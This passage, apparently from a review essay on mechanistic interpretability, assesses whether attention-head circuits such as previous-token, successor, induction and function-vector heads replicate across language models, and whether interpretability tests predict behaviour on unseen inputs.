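The table doesn't quite support this. On variable binding, previous-token heads are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing them lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32 of its 79 points and OLMoE's by 38 of its 91, a 41% loss in each model.

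Looking only at the largest effect also hides similarities. On the indirect object task, removing the S-inhibition heads, which attend to the giver's name, lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo. They are missing from Pythia's cell in the table only because its previous-token heads had a larger effect. In OLMoE, removing them left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore matter in all three models.

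Which group has the largest effect also depends on which parts of the model have backups. If three stages work in sequence, removing one that has backups may have little effect, while removing one without them may eliminate nearly all of the model's performance. The group with the largest effect could therefore differ between two models that follow the same steps. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and reversed the model's preference, from a logit difference of +4.00 to −0.47. We would expect this if the two groups can partly compensate for each other.

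The table may exaggerate the differences between the models, but backups probably don't explain all of them. In GPT-2 small's circuit, previous-token heads pass information to the induction heads. Removing Pythia's induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point, so its previous-token heads must contribute in some other way, unless other heads filled in for the missing ones. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy on this task by 26 points.

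### The supposed successor heads

The most surprising result was on ordered series in OLMoE. Removing the five supposed successor heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points from a baseline of 76.3%, while removing eight previous-token heads lowered it by 57.6 points. This may not be a failure to replicate successor heads, because Xu selected them differently from Gould and colleagues, who used the heads' OV weights to check whether they turn "Tuesday" into "Wednesday". Xu chose heads that attend strongly to the current item, which a head can do without promoting the next one.

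Two of the five heads were in layer 0. Gould and colleagues' score is designed for heads that read a token after the first MLP layer has processed it, and a head in layer 0 runs too early for that. In Pythia 1B, the top choice was L3H5, which gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion paper, lists it as a previous-token head. OLMoE may well have successor heads that this experiment never removed. Testing this would require computing the successor score for each head and ablating the heads that pass.

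The variable binding result is another reason not to identify heads by attention alone. In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to do the binding raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, a common pattern that doesn't depend on the content. When Xu excluded such heads and chose a new group, removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion backfired in OLMo, where some heads that mostly attend to the first token do support the task.

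The comparisons with random heads were also noisy. Xu repeatedly removed five random heads from the same layers as the supposed successor heads, ten times for each model:

| Model | "Successor" heads removed | Random heads removed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

In OLMo, all five chosen heads were in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads does great damage. Removing the chosen heads did 23 points more damage than removing random ones did on average, a difference of only 1.3 standard deviations. In Pythia, the difference was 0.6 standard deviations. Xu attributes the noise to layer 0, but none of the five Pythia heads is in that layer. These comparisons leave out the previous-token heads, so they don't show how much damage removing eight random heads instead would have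 done.

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may build many abilities on previous-token heads, since these heads were the main cause of OLMoE's performance on three of its four tasks. On one of the three, greater-than, disabling the previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points, while disabling the greater-than heads lowered it by 4.6. Xu bases this idea on a single mixture-of-experts model and presents it as a hypothesis to test on others.

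### Can GPT-2 small do the task?

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts for the indirect object task. This conflicts with Xu, who also claims that the model can't do the task, because it preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and ranked it first on 13%. If the claim were true, much of the work on the indirect object circuit would be about an ability the model barely has.

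The two studies probably tested different models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, "GPT-2 124M" has GPT-2 small's architecture but was trained with the nanoGPT code on FineWeb, a more recent collection of web text. It isn't the model OpenAI released in 2019. The 12-cell study uses the same name and doesn't explain the conflict with earlier results.

There is other evidence that the original model has the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked GPT-2 small's components by how the task's loss responds to small changes in their weights, averaged over paraphrases of each prompt. They report perfect precision in recovering the published indirect object heads among the top ten. Models with fewer than a billion parameters can also learn the task, although that was the smallest size at which models in Xu's comparison solved it reliably. Tigges and colleagues found that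 every Pythia model they tested except the 70-million-parameter one learned it.

If Xu did test the FineWeb model, the low score would mean that two models with the same architecture and size can differ in whether they have the ability at all, depending on their training.

### Same training text, different seeds

Xu tested only one training run of each billion-parameter model, so the differences between them could come from the random seed, the architecture or the data. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories six times, changing only the random seed. Some of the text included a secret code that the model had to reproduce later. All six models learned to retrieve the code, but the method picked out a different group of heads in each.

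In one run, retrieval depended on four heads in layer 0. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers cut it only to 83%. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. A mechanism therefore may not recur in the same place even when models share data and architecture. Trott found the same for previous-token heads.

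Xu then removed four layer-0 heads from the second run, choosing those with the same numbers as in the first. Accuracy fell to 25%, and Xu concluded that both runs use these heads. But heads with the same number in different runs don't necessarily do the same thing, and the reported controls for the second run cover only later layers. Removing any four layer-0 heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

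The two runs share a skill but may also differ in how well it generalizes to new inputs. Xu reports that on prompts with distracting tokens and a longer gap between the code and the question, the second run reached 66% accuracy and the first reached 33%. However, the paper also reports that the first run scored 94% on such prompts after 800 steps and 22% after 4,000, so the comparison depends heavily on when in training it is made.

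### Matching neurons on ordinary text

Most of these studies tested several models on a narrow set of prompts, but researchers can also compare models on ordinary text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained GPT-2 small models on 5 million tokens from The Pile. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity was most strongly correlated with it. To get the neuron's score, they subtracted the best correlation after randomly mixing the second model's neurons. A neuron with a best match of 0.75, against 0.20 after mixing, would score 0.55. They called neurons that scored above 0.5 *universal*.

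By the last checkpoint examined, only 5.7% of neurons were universal. Setting these to zero changed the models' predictions greatly, while doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. The universal neurons in the first layer caused a disproportionate share of the damage. The paper describes the comparison group both as controls and as all the remaining neurons, so its size is unclear. Still, the few neurons that recur across models seem to affect predictions far more than their number would suggest.

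A component may also appear in several models because nearly every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks within each of several models. In the Gemma-2 models, with one common search method, any two tasks shared most of their components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. For most models and tasks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit, unless the circuits were very small. With a different search method, the overlap between tasks was much lower. A researcher who finds the same heads in two models should therefore check whether they matter more for this task than for others.

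Two neurons that respond alike across millions of tokens probably do similar things on a wide range of inputs, so their match is stronger evidence of generality than a match found on prompts built from a template.

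## How have the claims about induction heads fared since 2022?

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in small models made only of attention layers. A year later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made two claims about them, and later researchers have tested both:

- *Narrow claim*: these heads continue the pattern A B … A with B, by finding the earlier A and copying what came after it.
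- *Broad claim*: these heads account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights.

The narrow claim has held up well, while the broad claim now looks true of small models and of one way of measuring in-context learning.

### Matching and copying

Suppose a text mentions "Zelkova Press" and later reaches "Zelkova" again, and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers work together:

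1. A previous-token head writes into each token's residual stream which token came before it. "Press" now carries the information that it follows "Zelkova".
2. At the second "Zelkova", the induction head looks for a token that follows "Zelkova" and attends to "Press".
3. The induction head's OV half raises the logit of "Press".

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Zelkova" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

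"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. In ordinary text, a head could promote "York" after "New" because the pair is common in the training data. In a random sequence, common phrases, grammar and topic don't help, so the earlier copy is the only useful information. The researcher can also draw new tokens for every trial, which would expose a rule tied to particular words. However, the test can't distinguish the two routes, since both lead to the same token.

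For a sequence of $s$ tokens followed by its repeat, the usual *prefix-matching score* is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. With four tokens there are three such weights, and a head with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, against about 0.011 for a random head. The score covers only where the head attends, so copying needs a separate check.

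### The evidence in 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They acknowledged that many researchers use the term for *few-shot learning*, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. They used this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but admitted that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

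In models with more than one layer, this token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and then stayed there. The rise happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such rise and did not form induction heads.

To go beyond this correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key, the vector that determines which queries it attracts, with the key of the token before it:

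$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. A head in such a model can match on the preceding token without relying on another head. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) reports the effect of removing heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context. The mechanism could also be read from these models' weights. One product of matrices compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, and another raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. The weights of models with MLP layers could not be read this way, and the paper has no ablations for its large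 models.

The evidence for the large models was the timing, plus examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated a sentence. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Another head worked on lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, each labelled with a number for the combination. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, even when the words differed. Both heads also passed the random-token test.

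The researchers graded their own evidence. These are the grades for their strongest argument in each case:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

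"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" says its argument would most plausibly be wrong if the sudden change is the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, because other mechanisms could then form at the same time.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

The first direct test in larger models seemed to support the broad claim. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Some of their tasks used invented patterns with meaningless labels. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, like "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows Llama's accuracy with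 ten examples in the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Heads changed | Letter task | Word task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| 1% induction heads removed | 59.7 | 96.2 |
| 3% induction heads removed | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| 3% random heads removed | 79.7 | 98.3 |
| 3% induction heads, matching attention blocked | 58.7 | 82.2 |

In the last row, the heads were kept but could not attend to tokens that had followed a similar token. This restriction alone caused most of the performance loss on the letter task and more than half of it on the word task, so the matching itself seems to matter, and it isn't limited to exact repeats.

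### Function-vector heads

Earlier work by Todd and colleagues had found a different kind of head. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding their combined output to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. To compare the two kinds, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found function-vector heads as follows:

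1. Average the head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which is roughly 50th to 100th place in a model with 1,024 heads. An experiment that removes the top 10% of induction heads will therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

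To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They ablated 1 to 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced it about as little as ablating random heads. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

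The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with at least 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads, though less so as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had therefore measured a real effect, but it wasn't a good stand-in for few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations hurt few-shot learning because some of the removed heads were also function-vector heads. This may not fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they removed at most 3% of heads, and in Yin and Steinhardt's models the heads ranked that highly for induction hardly overlap with those ranked that highly for function vectors. A difference in tasks could explain more. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt, so a head can produce the answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. When the answer is a capital city or an antonym, the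 model usually has to supply it from its knowledge.

The control also can't show whether the heads that do both jobs need their matching ability to represent a task, because it leaves those heads in place.

### Why the two measures disagree

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion experiment in three new models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, another started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and the third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

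They also measured the damage at each token position with 9% of heads removed. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads was fairly constant, while the damage from removing induction heads grew. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels constant damage. Suppose removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.10 at token 50 and 0.11 at token 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.02 and 0.08. The token-loss difference falls by 0.01 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, even though removing function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions.

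That is close to what happened in the ordinary model, where function-vector heads remained more important even late in the text. In the other two models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads. Those models also relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks. Most of the grown model's strongest induction heads were copies of two heads that had formed before the first duplication. So how much a model depends on induction heads can vary with how it was built, even among models of similar depth trained on the same text.

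### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used words such as "waxwing", which Llama-2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed the word after a run of random tokens, repeated the run, and patched one head just before the word should start again. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head was probably copying the whole word.

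They call these *concept induction heads*, and the familiar kind *token induction heads*. The two rankings overlapped little. Token heads mostly attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads mostly attend to the end of the next word.

The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words followed by a partial list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and ablated each kind of head. In Llama-2-7B:

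| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Either route is enough to copy English words. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the routes was less clear in Pythia and weaker for single-token words.

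These results support the narrow claim but also limit it. A model needs token induction heads when copying is the only way to get the answer, but it can repeat ordinary words without them. In Olsson and colleagues' examples, the same heads copied random tokens and handled translation or categories. Such heads also exist in the newer models, such as L11H2 in Llama-2-7B, which attends both to next tokens and to the ends of words, but they seem to be the exception.

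Concept heads and function-vector heads also affect the output differently. When Feucht and colleagues moved the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model wrote "child" in Chinese. Moving the function-vector heads' outputs between translation prompts changed the answer's language but kept its meaning. The separation isn't complete, since the same head ranked first on both the concept score and the function-vector score in each Llama model.

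### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them to develop its other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt had reason to think it did. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no function-vector heads later became induction heads.

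*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that skipped any token completing a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The loss of training signal alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model that skipped the same number of tokens chosen at random had 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. The model that skipped repeated pairs had 13.3% accuracy at that point.

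Yet that model did almost as well as the ordinary model on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, getting 19.5% correct against 20.6%. When the researchers left out examples that shared the correct answer, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. So some of the ordinary model's apparent skill came from copying answers from the examples. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered.

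The token-loss difference, by contrast, got worse during this model's training. When the researchers computed it only at positions where copying couldn't help, the sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared. The abrupt change seen in 2022 therefore mainly reflected models learning to copy.

The experiment makes it less likely that few-shot learning depends on a burst of strong induction heads. It can't rule out that weak ones help, because one head in the altered model still scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Both models had low accuracy, and the main comparison used one random seed. Prefix matching alone could also be misleading, since six of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied.

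### Are function-vector heads a kind of induction head?

Olsson and colleagues had allowed for "fuzzy" induction, in which A and B only need to resemble their earlier counterparts. If function-vector heads work this way, part of the broad claim could still be true. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that function-vector heads largely overlap (correlation 0.82) with *symbolic induction heads*, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first.

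The paper then tests the link in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector for the ABA pattern raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, and accuracy still reached 65% with seven symbolic induction heads disabled. On the ABB pattern, accuracy with a function vector was 89% whether or not the heads were disabled. The vector can therefore replace much or all of what these heads supply, as expected if they normally produce the information it carries. These results cover only two patterns in one model, and are weak evidence about tasks such as naming capitals.

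Widening the definition would also make the original test, which scores heads on random tokens, less reliable. A head that matches abstract roles needn't score highly on that test, and many function-vector heads don't by the end of training. The broad claim would then cover a family of similar mechanisms, and researchers would need a new way to identify them.

The role of function-vector heads is unsettled. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples, using three Pythia models. Some support the correct answer ("writers") and others oppose it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing,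 so ablating only the whole group would have suggested that these heads didn't matter.

A group of heads labelled cancellers on one task also supported the correct answer on antonyms, so the label describes a head's effect on a particular task, not a fixed role. However, the models weren't good at the main tasks. The 6.8-point gain, for example, was from 54.6% to 61.4% accuracy on a choice between two labels.

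### Which of the 2022 tests held up?

The random-token test and the analysis of weights, neither of which depends on particular words, had supported the narrow claim. Later tests that varied the input or the model gave similar results. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for continuing a repeated list of names transferred both ways in all nine pairs of prompt sets they compared for that task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits in five Pythia models, and these were largely interchangeable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* names induction heads as promising candidates for a mechanism that recurs across models, because their function, timing, relative position and links to other heads tend to match. But these tests concern what the heads can do, and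 couldn't have shown how much of in-context learning depends on them. Even for copying, *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the MLP layer beside the top induction head did at least as much damage as removing the head.

The ablations and the changed architecture linked induction heads to the token-loss difference in small models. That link has held up, and Yin and Steinhardt found it in larger models too. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the token-loss difference from few-shot learning, so the link should not be read as a result about few-shot learning.

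Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The claim rested on induction heads forming at the same time as an early jump in in-context learning, on selected examples, and on extrapolation from small models. All three were compatible with another mechanism taking over later, and the token-loss score, which stayed flat after the jump, did not reveal one. In Pythia, function-vector heads became strong many thousands of training steps after the jump. Extrapolation was misleading because the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads changes with model size.

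## Can any of these tests predict behaviour on unseen inputs?

Induction heads passed the random-token test in 2022, and the narrow claim about them has held up since. It is tempting to conclude that the random-token test is a good one. But a test is informative only if general mechanisms pass it much more often than heuristics do. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{heuristic})}$$

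The odds that a mechanism is general after it passes the test are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, passing doesn't change the odds.

The table compares two tests using invented pass rates. It assumes that, before the test, the mechanism is equally likely to be general or a heuristic.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| General mechanisms that pass | 95% | 60% |
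| Heuristics that pass | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.2 | 6 |
| Probability of being general after a pass | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Probability of being general after a failure | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Passing the lenient test is very weak evidence that a mechanism is general, and so is replication in a model trained on the same text. The strict test wrongly rejects 40% of general mechanisms, but passing it is much stronger evidence. Measuring a circuit's faithfulness on fresh prompts from the original template is probably a lenient test, because any rule that works on the template will do well.

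The likelihood ratios of several tests can be multiplied only if the tests make independent mistakes. Suppose two tests each have a ratio of 3. If they err independently, passing both gives a ratio of 9. If exactly the same mechanisms pass both, the ratio stays at 3. Two tests that use the same template are probably closer to the second case.

### The circularity in the record

To estimate these pass rates, we need a set of mechanisms already known to be general. Published work can't provide one, because researchers decide whether a mechanism is general by using such tests. Induction heads, for example, are considered general because they passed them. The pass rate among mechanisms considered general is therefore bound to be high. Selective publication probably inflates it further, because researchers rarely write up a mechanism that failed their first checks.

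Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring claims about mechanisms from interpretability results. They propose principles for such inferences, such as checking what stays the same across conditions, but do not give error rates for particular tests.

One solution is to build models that contain a known mechanism. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) mentions InterpBench, a benchmark of this kind that checks whether researchers' methods can recover planted algorithms. A similar benchmark could include planted heuristics, though pass rates for planted mechanisms might not apply to mechanisms that models learn by themselves.

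The other solution is to judge each test against an outcome that was not used to label the mechanism and is measured later or on held-out inputs. Elhelo and Geva came close to this when they checked scores computed from heads' weights against what those heads promote on prompts. Rai and colleagues also came close when they compared the overlap between circuits with how well the circuits transfer.

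### Which rule will a model follow?

Training many models lets a researcher count how often an internal pattern goes with a general rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get them all right by checking the nesting or by counting. A string like "))((" separates the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they classified these new ones differently from one another.

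Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for heads that track nesting. They called a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. They called a head a *hierarchical head* if its attention from the final token separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of all the models that mostly followed that rule, 68% had such a head. The likelihood ratio depends on both the 96% and how common the nesting rule was. If half the models mostly followed it, the ratio would be 24, and if 80% did, it would be 6.

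The ratio is easier to work out for a second group of 79 language models, which turned statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" A model that follows the sentence's structure moves "does" instead. The two rules agree on every training sentence. Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary. Their reported rates imply these counts:

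| | Head present | Head absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model mostly follows the structural rule | 45 | 8 |
| Model mostly moves the first auxiliary | 14 | 12 |

The likelihood ratio is (45/53)/(14/26), or about 1.6. Finding the head raises the probability of the structural rule only from 67% to 76%.

The researchers also made predictions for bracket models that they hadn't used to fit their predictors. They scored these predictions by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule ranks above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. When they left out models at random, predictions based on the hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but predictions based only on the models' size and training settings scored 0.95. When they left out every model with a given combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the predictions from size and settings fell to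 0.54, while those from the heads scored 0.73. So looking inside a model helped most when it was unlike the models already studied.

Ablation would have given a misleading picture. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, models with heads that always favour violations became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help. But most models with hierarchical heads had another kind, which favours violations only when the string ends on one, and these models followed the rule more closely after ablation. In the question models, ablating the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average.

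The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.24 across models. A researcher who kept only heads that mattered on familiar strings could have discarded a useful predictor.

Some models used a heuristic only on unfamiliar inputs. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. That rule gets half of the unbalanced familiar strings wrong, so these models must have used something else during training and normal testing. Their answers on familiar strings did not show that they would use this rule on new ones.

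These results come from very small models, the largest with about 19 million parameters. Li and colleagues also knew the competing rules in advance and could train hundreds of models, neither of which is usually possible with a large language model. They describe the mismatch between prediction and ablation as proof that it can happen, not a general result.

### Will this answer be right?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with existing models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked whether a known mechanism could predict which answers would be correct after the prompts changed. In the indirect object task, for example, one variable in the mechanism is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works like this:

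1. Find where the model represents the variable, using familiar prompts.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save the variable's value.
3. Insert that value into runs on several familiar prompts with other names.
4. Check how often the model now gives the name in the corresponding position.

The more often this works, the more likely the method considers the original answer to be correct.

The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with linear probes trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, for one change per task. Where a method has several versions, the table gives the best result.

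| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Probe on causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, new examples in prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
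| Following instructions, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. But it differs from the probes in both its procedure and its features. Comparing the two probe columns isolates the effect of the features. Probes on causal variables did better than probes on the last token in all six settings of the first three tasks. They did about the same in the other two tasks, perhaps because the causal variables there were at the last token.

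The AUROC of 0.997 suggests that the position variable still matters when the prompt is in another language. It doesn't show that the mechanism works as well as before, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. If the inserted values worked half as often on every new prompt, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same.

Huang and colleagues also came close to validating a causal test. They scored each candidate location for a variable by how often swapping the value there changed the answer as the proposed mechanism predicts. Locations with higher scores were generally better predictors of whether the model answered correctly. This relationship broke down among the highest scores, where some early-layer locations predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. The researchers suspect the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

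The method needs a good description of the mechanism to start with, and the technique used to locate variables assumes that the model represents them linearly. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) scores individual answers by how robust the model's internal computation is. These scores separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.75 across five sets of questions.

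The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is a public competition on a similar problem. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions. The alterations include new wording, typos, irrelevant information and changes that make the problem unsolvable. The organisers score entries by accuracy on a private test set, which avoids the circularity in the published record. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

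However, entrants in the competition don't have to identify a mechanism, and may use token probabilities or any other black-box statistic. Štefánik and colleagues report that a simple probe on the model's activations was 58% accurate and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A winning entry could therefore predict robustness very well without providing any evidence about the four tests.

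In their entry, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) noticed that whenever two of the four smaller models had robustness labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 out of 20 pairs). This suggested that robustness depends more on the problem than on how a particular model solves it. They trained a probe to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem, and predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. These predictions were right for 10 of 14 hidden cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track, compared with 9 and 12 for a fixed guess per model.

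The relationship didn't hold everywhere. On the competition's published cases for smaller models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88, but on problems from another collection, MATH, it had 0.35, which means that harder problems were more robust there. Another method did best in the team's own tests, with an AUROC of 0.87, but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. These samples are tiny, though the reversal on MATH is based on 137 cases. A test that predicts well on one set of problems may also need checking on a different kind of problem.

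Ishraq and colleagues also shifted one model's activations along the probe's direction. This changed the probe's reading but not how long the model reasoned, though they tried only one layer and one strength. As with Li and colleagues' attention heads, the probe predicted something that intervention didn't seem to change.

### Stable circuits

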